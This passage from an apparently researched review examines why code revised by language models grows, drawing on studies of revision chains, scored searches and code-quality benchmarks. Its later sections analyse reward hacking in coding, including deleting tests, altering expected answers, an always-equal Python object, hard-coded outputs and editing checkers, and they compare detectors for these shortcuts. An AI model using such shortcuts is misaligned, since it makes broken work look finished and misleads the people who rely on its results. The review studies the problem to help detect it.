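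In 87% of the 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures in 300 edits. Random mutation, as used in classical genetic programming, produced about 143 from the same starting points, even with a limit on program depth. Gurkan and colleagues didn't measure code size, but a chain that keeps returning to the same few structures can't keep growing.

The wording of the request and the choice of model made a large difference here too. A request for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 structures, while a request for "a small mutation" led to 1.7. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes kept a single structure for all 300 edits, although its Python grew more than fortyfold when it was told to make the code better. A model's tendency to add code is therefore not fixed. The small language also has no comments, error handling or logging, which are easy to add to a Python program.

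Premise 2 is harder to judge when the gain is speed. Max Woolf's *write better code* (January 2025) reports a hundredfold speed-up, so at least some of the added code was useful. But the trial was a single chain on one puzzle, and it doesn't show how much of the final program was necessary for the speed-up. Javaji and colleagues' results don't settle the question either, because they scored their programs on tests, readability and suitability but didn't time them.

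### Scored searches grow much less

Pelleriti and colleagues traced 121 searches across four search frameworks and five language models. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical, such as packing circles, and used Python. The other ten were C++ problems from programming contests in which a judge awards a score. As each search ran, the researchers compared the length of the best program so far with that of the starting program.

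On the mathematics tasks, the final program had a median of 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program. The median ratio was about 1.0 on the contest problems, where the starting programs were already large. The number of numeric constants, which act as adjustable settings, grew more than the number of lines on the mathematics tasks, with a median ratio of 1.70.

Some of the contrast with unselected chains comes from the small number of edits behind each winner, but the difference per edit is still very large. Median growth on the mathematics tasks was 1.33-fold over six edits, or about 5% per edit. Claude's code grew 44-fold over four revisions, or about 158% per revision.

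Code can still grow substantially during a scored search, as the fourfold growth in *AdaExplore* showed. The figures from Pelleriti and colleagues also describe only the best programs, and the other versions may have been longer.

Their searches rewrote a lot of code, but the programs grew little. In the median search, about 30% of added lines had appeared in an ancestor of the same program and then been deleted. This share rose during 118 of the 121 searches. In one, the model deleted the line `cooling_rate = 0.99992`, restored it within five iterations, then deleted and restored it again. The paper's main text describes all these lines as exact copies. But according to its appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing, so the share of exact copies must be lower. Either way, counting added lines would greatly overstate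 how much these programs grew.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement on mathematics tasks required new code. They took 36 programs from the middle of searches and used a standard optimiser to adjust a few numbers in each, leaving the rest of the code unchanged. They limited the optimiser to 24 attempts per program.

Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 programs, the researchers compared the tuned score with the best score the full search eventually reached, and tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. On one geometry problem, the search finished at 0.521, while tuning a program from the same search gave 0.886.

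For these programs, any code the search added later was unnecessary for the final score. But the test doesn't show that all the growth was waste, because a program from the middle of a search may already contain useful additions.

Individual edits show that a growth ratio doesn't measure waste. In one search, the model replaced a three-line placeholder with a 127-line optimiser. The program grew about fortyfold, and its score rose by 0.991. In another search, the model deleted the program's entire final stage and adjusted some numbers, and the score rose by 0.067.

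The contest organisers keep private tests, which can show whether gains in the public score were real. Pelleriti and colleagues used them to rescore the winning programs from 30 searches. They found that the private score rose along with the public one in 9 cases, fell in 9 and didn't change in 12. On one problem, three of the four frameworks produced programs with higher public scores but lower private ones.

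The typical contest program ended up about as long as it began, so overfitting to the public tests evidently doesn't require much growth. The researchers didn't compare each program's growth with its private score, which would show directly whether the overfitted programs were longer.

### Measuring waste when the task itself grows

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models on 36 problems, each with three to eight rounds of new requirements. Agents kept their code between rounds but not the conversation. The researchers measured waste in two ways, as erosion (complexity concentrated in already complex functions) and as verbosity (duplicated or wordy lines).

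To calculate erosion, they first give each function f a "mass" based on its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its number of source lines, SLOC:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 25 |
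| C | 12 | 49 | 84 |

Only C is above the threshold, so erosion is 84 / 125 = 0.67, close to the average for the agents in the study. Now suppose a new feature needs eight more decisions and about 50 more lines. If the agent puts everything into C, C grows to 100 lines with a complexity of 20. Its mass becomes 200, and erosion rises to 200 / 241 = 0.83. If the agent instead writes two new functions, each 25 lines long with a complexity of 5, the program grows by the same amount but erosion falls to 84 / 175 = 0.48.

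Because the measure uses a threshold, it can change abruptly. When a function's complexity goes from 10 to 11, all of its mass moves into the complex category.

The formula for verbosity counts each line only once, even if it has both faults:

verbosity = (lines that are flagged as wasteful, duplicated or both) / (all lines)

The flags come from 137 rules for patterns such as a variable that the program uses only once. If a 200-line program has 60 flagged lines and 50 duplicated ones, and 20 lines are in both groups, its verbosity is (60 + 50 − 20) / 200 = 0.45.

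Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Nearly all the increase in verbosity came from duplication, which rose by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns rose by 0.3%.

In one attempt by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python library to read command-line options, but the last used its own code, with a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

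Correctness also declined, with the pass rate on core tests falling from 64.6% at the start of problems to 35.5% at the end. Core tests cover behaviour that the requirements state or show directly. No agent finished any problem without failing a test.

Messy code may not be the main cause of that decline. Later requirements can be harder, and an agent that crashed partway through a problem scored zero on all its remaining rounds. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) partly controls for these effects, and most of its agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they extended a reference program than when they built on their own code. Their earlier work clearly held them back, but missed requirements could explain this just as well as bloated code. Weaker agents often missed early requirements, while the strongest ones more often failed at corrections or broke something that had worked.

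Orlanski and colleagues also checked whether their measures predicted the next round's results. Erosion had almost no correlation with the next pass rate (−0.018). Line count correlated more strongly with the pass rate (−0.212) and had a correlation of 0.502 with the cost of the next round. So longer programs were noticeably more expensive to extend and slightly more likely to fail. Later rounds also tend to have longer programs and different requirements, so these correlations don't show that length caused either problem. They suggest that a complexity measure isn't automatically more informative than a line count.

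### Comparison with human programmers

For a human baseline, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects at up to 30 points in each project's history:

| | Agents | Human projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity added per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Erosion added per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share of histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
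| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the average agent program. But human code usually became more verbose over time too, so the speed of the increase distinguishes agents from people much better than the increase itself.

Even the comparison of speed is rough, because a step for an agent is a whole set of new requirements, while a step for a human project is the gap between two sampled changes, which could cover one bug fix or several years of work. No human programmers solved the benchmark's own problems. The researchers also based their wordiness rules partly on habits they had seen in agents' code, which could make agents look worse than people with different bad habits.

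Some duplication is deliberate, too. The widely used *transformers* library scored 0.451, about the same as the agents, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. These objections make the exact multiples unreliable, though they are unlikely to account for a gap this large.

### Better prompts, feedback and newer models

Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts meant to improve quality. The "anti-slop" prompt listed things to avoid, such as heavy nesting and unnecessary checks. The other told the agent to plan before writing code. Here are the results of the anti-slop prompt, where "rounds passed" is the share of rounds in which the program passed every test:

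| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Rounds passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The anti-slop prompt made the code much tidier from the start, but the code generally still deteriorated about as fast as it did with the basic prompt. GPT 5.4 was an exception, and its code improved over the course of a problem. The tidier code wasn't necessarily more correct. GPT 5.5 passed 29 of the 196 rounds with the basic prompt and 18 with the anti-slop prompt. The two quality prompts raised costs by about 12% on average.

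In a different setting, where models had only one attempt, Kadam found that instructions to write high-quality code increased the number of maintainability problems detected by automatic analysis for every model in the main comparison. A quality prompt can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on which flaws a study counts.

Feedback after each round seems to work better than advice beforehand. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents received reports on the complexity of the functions they had written. All four models finished *SlopCodeBench* problems with significantly lower erosion than when they received only a reminder, and average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 throughout. The agents edited 87% to 94% of the functions flagged in the reports. On tasks that involved updating existing software, the effect was statistically clear for only two of the four models.

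This is good evidence that agents can avoid high erosion when they know which functions to fix. It is weaker evidence about program size, because an agent can reduce erosion to almost zero by splitting every complex function until none exceeds the threshold, and the Java experiment shows that splitting functions can make a program longer.

Newer models don't always write cleaner code. Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion fell across three OpenAI models, from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.64 for GPT 5.3 Codex and 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but rose slightly for Anthropic's, from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. In tests published in October 2026, which included *SlopCodeBench*, Kadam found that maintainability generally rises with capability across thirteen models. Today's models may therefore not repeat the fortyfold code growth seen with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

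The table below sets out the main results by kind of revision. Growth is in lines of code unless the entry gives another measure.

| Kind of revision | Study | Growth | Change in correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unselected, vague requests | Javaji and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 24- to 44-fold | Pass rate often near zero by turn 4 |
| Unselected, more detailed mathematics | Javaji and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.8-fold, in words | 74% correct on the last turn |
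| Unselected, readability | Peitek and colleagues | About 1.3-fold | A few programs broke in each round |
| Unselected, small language | Gurkan and colleagues | Not measured; few structures | Not measured |
| Unselected, "write better code" | Woolf's trial | Extra features; no ratio | One crash, then about 100 times as fast as the original |
| Scored search, mathematics | Pelleriti and colleagues | 1.33-fold | Visible scores rose; no held-out tests |
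| Scored search, contests | Pelleriti and colleagues | About 1.0-fold | Private score up in 9 of 30 cases, down in 9 |
| Extension task | Orlanski and colleagues | Verbosity up in 75.5% of attempts, erosion in 77% | Core pass rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5% |

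## Whether bloat theory explains the growth

The mechanisms behind bloat in genetic programming don't explain the largest growth in model-revised code, which was fortyfold. Nearly all of them need selection, and that growth happened in chains that kept every version. These mechanisms may still explain part of the much smaller growth in scored searches. The wording of the request and habits learned in training are better candidates for explaining the fortyfold growth, although the evidence on training comes mostly from chat answers rather than code.

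### How a model's edits differ from random ones

Crossover and mutation are variation operators: they make new programs out of old ones. A language model can do the same job. In *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024) describe a system that puts the parent program into a prompt, asks the model to rephrase it or combine it with another program, and checks that the reply is well formed. If a mutated program is malformed, the system carries the parent forward unchanged.

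They describe classical variation as "blind to meaning". A language model, by contrast, has learned from a vast amount of human-written code, so its edits usually make some sense in context. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 to rephrase `(x0 * x1) + (1 - 0)`, and it returned `(x0 * x1) + 1`. The model removed the inert subtraction of zero in one step, which crossover could do only by luck.

Hemberg and colleagues also tracked program size, in 30 runs with populations of ten. When GPT-3.5 only created and varied the programs, average size rose until about generation 15 and then levelled off. When it also chose which programs became parents and which survived, average size kept rising. This may mean that models tend to select longer programs, but the populations were tiny and the problem (finding x₀² + x₁²) was easy. Ordinary genetic programming produced larger solutions than either version,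 but this is weak evidence about bloat because only the model-based versions included a step that simplified solutions.

### Protection from damage

The protection theory assumes that edits are made at random places in the program, but a model that reads the whole program can edit the effective code directly, however much inert code surrounds it.

Models do break programs when they revise them, but inert code can make this more likely rather than less. In many revision loops, the model writes out the entire program again, so each extra line is another chance to make a mistake. Crossover always produces a valid tree, so a change inside a useless branch does no harm. But in Python, an unclosed string stops the whole file from running, even if it is in a function that nothing calls. One of Llama's failures in the plotting chain described earlier was of this kind.

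Suppose a model makes a mistake like that on one line in a thousand. A complete rewrite would leave a 40-line program working 96% of the time (0.999⁴⁰) and a 400-line program working 67% of the time (0.999⁴⁰⁰). If both contain the same 20 effective lines, selection against broken programs would favour the shorter one.

Protection is more plausible when the model sends patches, which change only a few lines. The number of edits then doesn't rise with program length, which was also the condition for protection in Stevenson's experiments. The fourfold growth in *AdaExplore* came from repeated patching. But patching also makes it easier to add code than to reorganise it, which would cause growth without protection. Pelleriti and colleagues ran searches with patches and searches with full rewrites, so comparing growth between the two would be an easy first test.

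### Removal bias and crossover bias

Removal bias, in its original form, depends on crossover inserting a branch whose size is unrelated to the size of the branch it removed. A model writes replacement code to fit a specific place in a program, so the size of the new code is likely to be related to the size of the code it replaces.

A modified version of the theory could still apply to scored searches. Deleting a function that other code calls will break a program, whereas adding a function that nothing calls usually won't. A search that discards broken versions may therefore discard more versions that shrank than versions that grew. This could happen even if the edits aren't blind, as long as deletions fail more often than additions.

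There is a little indirect evidence on whether bloat theory explains the growth. Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to sort edits into nine types, including "composition", which adds a component and keeps the existing logic. Composition edits were 1.21 times as common in the ancestry of winning programs as among all edits. Additions therefore did somewhat well under selection, but this may be because they were useful, not just because they were unlikely to break the program. About two-thirds of edits also had more than one label, which makes the effect of additions harder to isolate. A proper test would compare how often removing 20 lines breaks a program with how often adding 20 lines does.

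Crossover bias is a less likely explanation. It requires an operator that keeps producing tiny programs, such as one-node fragments, that selection then removes. An unselected chain has no crossover, and a model asked to combine two programs writes a new one instead of swapping random pieces, so there is no obvious source of these fragments.

### The greater number of long programs

Only Langdon and Poli's explanation could work without selection. A revision method that sampled evenly from all possible programs would drift towards long ones because there are more of them.

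Language models don't sample all programs with equal probability. In the six-input example given earlier, each additional function multiplied the number of possible trees by nearly 96. A model that gave each tree less than 1/96 of the probability of a tree with one function fewer would still be more likely to produce short programs. Whether a model tends to produce longer programs depends on how it spreads its probability, which we can't learn by counting programs.

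Most of Gurkan and colleagues' chains kept returning to a few structures, and many ended by alternating between two programs. The exception was GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, which produced up to 225 structures. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it, so bloat theory may be more useful for reasoning models. However, each comparison used only one chain per prompt, and greater variety doesn't necessarily mean that the code grows.

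Their classical baseline can't show whether bloat theory explains the growth either. The limit on tree depth kept its programs comparable in size with the model's, but also prevented them from bloating.

Claude Sonnet 4 fits this theory poorly. It explored the least of the seven models in that study, but its Python code grew the most in the chains run by Javaji and colleagues. The two studies used different languages and prompts, so this isn't decisive. Still, if growth came from exploring many equivalent programs, we would expect code to grow slowly when a model explores very little.

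### The apparent reversal

In genetic programming, programs bloat under selection and much less without it. With language models, the largest reported growth (44-fold) occurred without selection, while the winning programs in scored searches grew by a third or not at all.

The size equation from genetic programming separates the effect of selection from the effect of revision itself. In an unselected chain, every version has exactly one child, so the selection term is zero. Claude's code grew about 2.6-fold per revision over the first four revisions. All of that growth comes from the revision term, which is zero on average under symmetric crossover in genetic programming.

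Protection, removal bias and crossover bias all work through selection, so they cannot cause growth in unselected chains, whatever the task or model. The growth can still fit the definition of bloat, but premise 3 also requires the mechanisms to be the same.

It's much less clear that selection prevents growth in model-revised code. Here is how the two main studies differ:

| | Javaji and colleagues | Pelleriti and colleagues |
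| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | Short data-science problems | Mathematical optimisation and programming contests |
| Starting program | The model's first answer | A supplied program, already large in the contests |
| What the model sees | Its last answer and a one-line request | The task, scores and earlier programs |
| Revisions behind the final program | 11 | Typically 4 to 6 |
| Reported growth | Average across problems | Median for the best program so far |

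Differences in starting size alone could produce a large gap in growth ratios. Adding 100 lines to a 20-line answer gives a ratio of 6, while adding 100 lines to a 1,000-line contest program gives 1.1.

The last row also matters because genetic programming studies usually report the average size of the whole population. A line that tracks only the best program so far stays flat until the search finds a better one, however long the failed programs are. In the median search, the best program appeared about halfway through for contest tasks and about three-quarters of the way through for mathematics tasks. After that point, the line shows nothing about what the model was writing.

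Some revision chains without selection hardly grow. The Java files that GPT-5.1 refactored five times grew about 1.3-fold, which is close to the figure for scored searches in mathematics. A lack of selection therefore isn't enough to produce fortyfold growth, and we can't tell from these studies how much of the difference in growth is due to selection.

### Requests to improve

Perhaps models treat "improve this" as "add something". The best evidence is from Javaji and colleagues, because they changed the instruction while keeping the model and problems the same. Claude's code grew less than a quarter as much under a request for readability as under "make it better". GPT-OSS-20B's code grew 34-fold under "make it better" but only 8-fold under a request for speed.

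The vague requests began with "This code is good", according to the paper's list of exact prompts (the wording in the main text differs slightly). A model that treats the code as good has no fault to fix, so adding features is an easy way to comply.

The association between improving and adding also appears in ordinary English. *More is Better* (Winter, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) found that verbs such as "improve" appear in contexts more like those of "add" than those of "subtract". In a large collection of American English, "add" was about 200 times as common as "subtract". This ratio exaggerates the imbalance because "subtract" is mostly used for arithmetic; "more" was only 2.4 times as common as "less". The paper also found that GPT-3 leaned towards addition when completing sentences.

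Early experiments with chat models also suggest a bias towards adding, but the results vary a lot. Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, asked models how to make a four-brick tower and a five-brick tower the same height. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick in all 1,000 answers, while Llama 3.1 70B removed one in 98% of its valid answers. When asked to improve summaries, Mistral 7B made them longer in 59% to 75% of cases.

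Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, compared people with GPT-4 and GPT-4o on two tasks, making a grid symmetrical and editing a summary. Both models had a stronger preference for adding than people did. When removing things took fewer steps than adding them, people added less often, but GPT-4 added more often. Positively worded instructions led both models to add more in the summary task but had no statistically significant effect in the grid task, so the study doesn't show a general effect of wording on how models make changes.

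None of these experiments involved code, and the request can't be the whole explanation, because growth was still tenfold when the request was for readability. The growth also isn't specific to programs. When Javaji and colleagues asked for more novel versions of short scientific ideas, Llama's answers grew 16-fold and Claude's about fourfold. Some of that growth probably happened because only the first prompt set a 200-word limit.

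### Length preferences learned in training

Models may also write long code because training rewarded long answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to earn high rewards. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model can learn to favour length itself.

Kadam cites early work by Singhal and colleagues, who found that longer responses accounted for most of the improvement in reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes writing style, especially length, as the most common thing for models to exploit. It also reports that some reward models that grade reasoning step by step give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same.

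Some training methods favour length even when the reward itself doesn't. GRPO, a popular method, has the model answer the same question several times and scores each answer relative to the others. It then divides that score by the length of the answer. *CAPE* (2025) describes the consequence, which is that long wrong answers receive smaller penalties. Here is an example with a relative score of −1 for wrong answers and +1 for right ones:

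| Answer | Tokens | Push per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, short | 200 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, long | 800 | −0.00125 |
| Right, short | 200 | +0.005 |
| Right, long | 800 | +0.00125 |

Training discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a quarter as much as each token of the short one. Among right answers, the same division favours shorter ones. A model trained this way could therefore learn to be long-winded mainly on problems it can't solve.

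In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The extra length was evidently not needed for better answers, since a modified method that rescales rewards to discourage unnecessary length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while average length rose only from 1,171 tokens to 1,178.

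But not all reward models score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five on school mathematics problems, measuring how often each scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. One model did much better when the correct answer was the verbose one (84%) than when it was the concise one (50%). The other four did better when the correct answer was the concise one, in one case by 81% to 56%.

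A learned preference for length is the closest thing to a bloat mechanism that could operate in a chain of revisions without selection, because the selection would have happened earlier, during training. The mechanism would still differ from bloat in genetic programming, where extra length survives because of its links with fitness, such as protection from damage. A learned preference arises because training rewards length directly or penalises it too little.

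The argument is weakest in extending from chat to code, because a model could easily learn to write long explanations but short functions. Kadam notes that researchers haven't studied how either training mechanism affects code quality, and that nobody appears to have measured directly whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

### Defensive code, new requirements and necessary complexity

Some added code guards against inputs that the tests never try. The loop version of the digit function never stops on a negative number, and a two-line check fixes that:

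```python
def digit_sum(n):
    if n < 0:
        raise ValueError("n must not be negative")
    tally = 0
    while n:
        tally += n % 10
        n //= 10
    return tally
```

The function is a third longer, and the check has no effect on any number in the puzzle. Counting lines would show growth without a gain, even though the function is safer. The shutdown handler in Max Woolf's chain was a similar addition, but we can't infer from one handler what share of typical growth is defensive. Javaji and colleagues counted lines without separating checks from features, and they also mention expanding comments and demonstration code in one chain.

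New requirements are the obvious explanation for growth in extension tasks. From the 1970s onwards, the software engineer Meir Lehman proposed a series of "laws" about how large programs change over the years. One is that a program used in the real world must keep gaining functions to satisfy its users. Another is that its complexity increases unless someone works to reduce it.

Lehman meant these laws for programs whose surroundings keep changing, and he excluded programs that only have to meet a fixed specification. The laws therefore fit *SlopCodeBench*, but not a chain that revises a solution to one unchanging puzzle. The law about complexity is also consistent with the low erosion that complexity reports produced in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. That law doesn't explain why the agents' code deteriorated faster than human code.

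Finally, some of the extra complexity may be necessary. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the odds of a better score were 3.6 times as high for edits that added or removed an external library, 1.6 times as high for edits that made the same computation more efficient, and 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm. But useful edits don't have to add code. One of the paper's efficiency examples replaced a full sort with a partial one, and importing a library can shorten a program.

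Necessary complexity may reasonably explain some of the growth in scored searches. It is a poor explanation for the fortyfold growth in Claude's code, because that code passed fewer tests as it grew. Gains in speed could justify some of the added code, but hardly in programs that no longer worked.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions:

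| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Protection | Growth needs selection; programs padded with inert code have more working children |
| Removal bias | Growth needs selection; edits that shorten a program break it more often |
| Crossover bias | Growth needs selection and a steady supply of very short, poor programs |
| More long programs | Growth can occur without selection; models that explore more widely grow their code more |
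| Requests to improve | Growth occurs without selection but mostly stops under neutral wording |
| Learned length preference | Growth continues under neutral wording; it is smaller in models trained to avoid excess length |
| Defensive code | Added code is inert on ordinary inputs but matters on unusual ones |
| New requirements | Growth mostly stops when the requirements stop changing |
| Necessary complexity | Deleting the added code lowers the score or makes the program slower |

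The most useful experiment would run the same model on the same task, with and without selection. Every run would start from the same program and use the same prompt, including the original problem. In each round, the model would write four revisions. One group of runs would continue from the revision with the best visible score, and the other from one chosen at random. Random choice is a better comparison than a chain with only one revision per round because both groups then generate the same number of programs.

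Researchers should measure every revision, not just the one that survives. Suppose a 100-line program has four revisions, of 110, 120, 130 and 140 lines, and the 110-line revision scores best. The average revision adds 25 lines, but selection reduces the growth to 10. Measuring only the survivor would miss most of the model's tendency to add code. Protection and removal bias instead predict that selection adds to the growth.

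Part of this analysis can be done without new runs. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded the full source code of 10,672 programs, along with their parents and scores, which should be enough to calculate both terms of the size equation for most of their searches.

A second experiment would vary the wording of the prompt. The model would be asked to improve the program in one group of chains, to rewrite it without changing its behaviour in another, and to improve it while keeping its length the same in a third. If programs in the second group don't grow, the request for improvement is the main cause of growth. If they do grow, a learned preference for length becomes more likely. If the equal-length programs score as well as the longer ones, the extra code wasn't needed to reach that score.

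These chains also need a control for the effects of the procedure itself. In a sham revision, researchers give the model the program in the usual format and instruct it to return the program unchanged. Any growth must then come from copying errors, reformatting or a tendency to add comments, and researchers can subtract it from the growth in the other groups.

Researchers can measure inert code by deleting one block at a time and rerunning the program. If no output changes, they leave the block out and test the next one on the shortened program. If they restored each block before testing the next, both copies of a duplicated check would appear inert, even though deleting both might change the output.

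The result depends on the inputs, so it makes sense to run the procedure twice. The procedure removes the check in the digit function when the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 100,000, but keeps it when −1 is added. Code that is inert only in the first run is defensive or has some other effect that the ordinary tests don't reveal. Timing the program before and after each deletion would also identify blocks that only make it faster.

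*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compares two methods of training the same Qwen3-8B model. Both improved its chat answers, but only standard GRPO made them much longer. Running both trained models through the same revision chains would be an unusually clean test of whether a learned preference for length carries over from chat to programs. If the code also grew more under the model with longer chat answers, that would be direct evidence that it does.

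## When gamed code is longer and when it is shorter

Premise 4, that gamed code shows up as surplus size, holds for only some kinds of reward hacking. A shortcut added to a working solution makes a program longer, but one that replaces the solution often makes it shorter. Several common shortcuts don't change the program's size.

### How each kind of shortcut changes size

Suppose a model has written a digit function that gets 399 wrong, and the tests look like this:

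```python
def test_digit_sum():
    assert digit_sum(7) == 7
    assert digit_sum(48) == 12
    assert digit_sum(399) == 21
```

Deleting the last line makes the tests pass and shortens the test file. Changing the 21 to whatever the function returns also makes them pass, but leaves the number of lines the same. Neither edit changes the function, so a monitor that measures only the program would detect nothing. The program also lacks any code that a real fix would have added.

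Other shortcuts replace the solution. A program that always prints the same answer needs only a line or two, however hard the problem is. So does one that exits with a success code before any test can fail. A model can also fake the comparison:

```python
class Anything(int):
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def digit_sum(n):
    return Anything()
```

Python calls `__eq__` to decide whether two values are equal, so this result equals every expected answer. The code is longer than the two-line honest function but shorter than the six-line loop version. The same trick would not need more code if the task were to write a database.

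Some shortcuts change the problem instead of solving it. In *Countdown-Code*, models must combine a set of numbers to reach a target, and they can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that checks the answer. One trained model cheated on 96% of puzzles, always by editing the checking file and almost always by removing the check. Another cheated on 61%, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. Changing a target from 24 to 23 adds no lines and no syntax-tree nodes.

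The table below summarises the usual effects, counting the program and its tests separately:

| Shortcut | Program | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting a failing test | Unchanged | Shorter |
| Changing an expected answer | Unchanged | Same length |
| Constant output or early exit | Usually much shorter | Unchanged |
| A result that equals everything | A few lines, whatever the task | Unchanged |
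| Changing the problem's numbers | Same length | Unchanged |
| Hard-coded answers instead of a solution | Depends on the number of tests | Unchanged |
| Branches for known inputs added to a solution | Longer | Unchanged |

Only the last of these reliably produces the surplus that premise 4 predicts.

### When a lookup table outgrows a real solution

Suppose a general solver takes 40 lines, while hard-coding takes two lines per visible test, one to recognise the input and one to return its answer. A lookup table for n tests then takes 2n lines, so it is shorter than the solver if there are fewer than 20 tests. If the model instead keeps the solver and adds a branch for every test, the program takes 40 + 2n lines, which is always longer than the solver alone.

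| Visible tests | Lookup table alone | Solver plus a branch for every test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 lines | 46 lines |
| 10 | 20 lines | 60 lines |
| 20 | 40 lines | 80 lines |
| 50 | 100 lines | 140 lines |
| 200 | 400 lines | 440 lines |

A model with a nearly working solver doesn't need to memorise every answer to pass the tests. If the solver already passes 18 of 20 tests, two hard-coded branches cover the rest, and the program grows from 40 lines to 44, a growth ratio of 1.1. GPT-5.1's ordinary refactoring of Java files produced a ratio of about 1.3, so growth alone would not distinguish this shortcut from honest changes.

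Whether gamed code is longer also depends on how length is measured. The earlier three-entry version of the digit function keeps its whole table on one line, so it stays two lines long however many answers it holds, and a monitor that counted lines would not detect any growth. Each new entry adds two syntax-tree nodes, however, and the table overtakes the honest one-liner in nodes at five entries and the loop version at eight.

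### Shortcuts in 173,561 coding attempts

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 attempts at programming-contest problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The model had up to three turns per attempt and saw test results between turns. It could rewrite the test file in some attempts but only read it in the others.

GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 of the attempts individually. The rest had failed the visible tests without changing them, and a rule labelled those as honest. A human annotator, working with a language model's help, agreed with the final labels on 97% of a sample of 305. The judge sorted the shortcuts like this:

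| Shortcut | Tests editable | Tests read-only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering with tests | 13,216 | Not possible |
| Hard-coded outputs | 81 | 11,937 |
| Branches for visible inputs, general code elsewhere | 95 | 8,850 |
| Bypassing the evaluation, such as an early exit | 89 | None |

When the model could edit the tests, 98% of its shortcuts involved tampering with them. When it couldn't, it memorised answers instead, and 43% of its shortcuts were branches beside more general code. Whether the gaming showed up in the program therefore depended mostly on whether the model could edit the test file. Similarly, in *Countdown-Code*, the model that learned to disable the check on arithmetic puzzles also cheated more often on separate coding problems, where cheating meant hard-coding the visible answers.

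These counts don't show how often models cheat in ordinary use, because the prompts told the model to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY", and the read-only version explicitly allowed hard-coding. With neutral wording, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 read-only attempts. But when the tests were editable, removing the phrase made little difference, and the model still took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts.

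### Does length help to detect them?

Jiang and colleagues compared detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random shortcut a higher score than a random honest attempt, which is 0.5 for guessing. They calculated AUC separately for each problem so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising the problems on which the model cheated most.

For example, suppose a detector scores programs by length. On one problem, two shortcuts are 10 and 30 lines long, and two honest programs are 20 and 40. The shortcut is longer in only one of the four possible pairs (30 against 20), so the AUC is 0.25. An AUC well below 0.5 means the detector would do better if its scores were reversed.

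These are some of the results:

| What the detector uses | Tests editable | Tests read-only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 features of the edits to the tests | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 7 features of the solution, including length | 0.614 | 0.978 |
| All 22 features | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Number of turns taken | 0.431 | 0.732 |
| Length of the final reply | 0.216 | 0.577 |

The first detector counts things like deleted tests and changed answers, and does not measure the length of the program. It scores exactly 0.500 on read-only attempts because no test can change there, so it rates every attempt the same. Its score of 0.988 on the other attempts is evidence that tampering is easy to find by comparing the old and new tests.

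Length is one of the seven features in the second detector, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how much it contributes. The other features include how many of the visible answers appear in the code and whether the program reads its input at all, which are much more direct signs of memorised answers. The 0.978 is therefore weak evidence that length helps detect them.

The length of the model's final reply is the closest available measure of program size, but it is a rough one because a reply can also contain explanations and a test file. With editable tests, reply length had an AUC of 0.216, which means the honest reply was longer in about 78% of comparisons, so flagging long replies would have done much worse than guessing. With read-only tests, replies with shortcuts were slightly longer, but the signal was weak. The limit of 600 tokens per turn also ruled out long programs.

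On the read-only attempts, the number of turns predicted cheating better than reply length did, with an AUC of 0.732. The model cheated more in attempts that ran to later turns, presumably because its earlier solutions had failed. Code growth could therefore look like a sign of cheating only because both become more common in later rounds.

### What a minimum length missed

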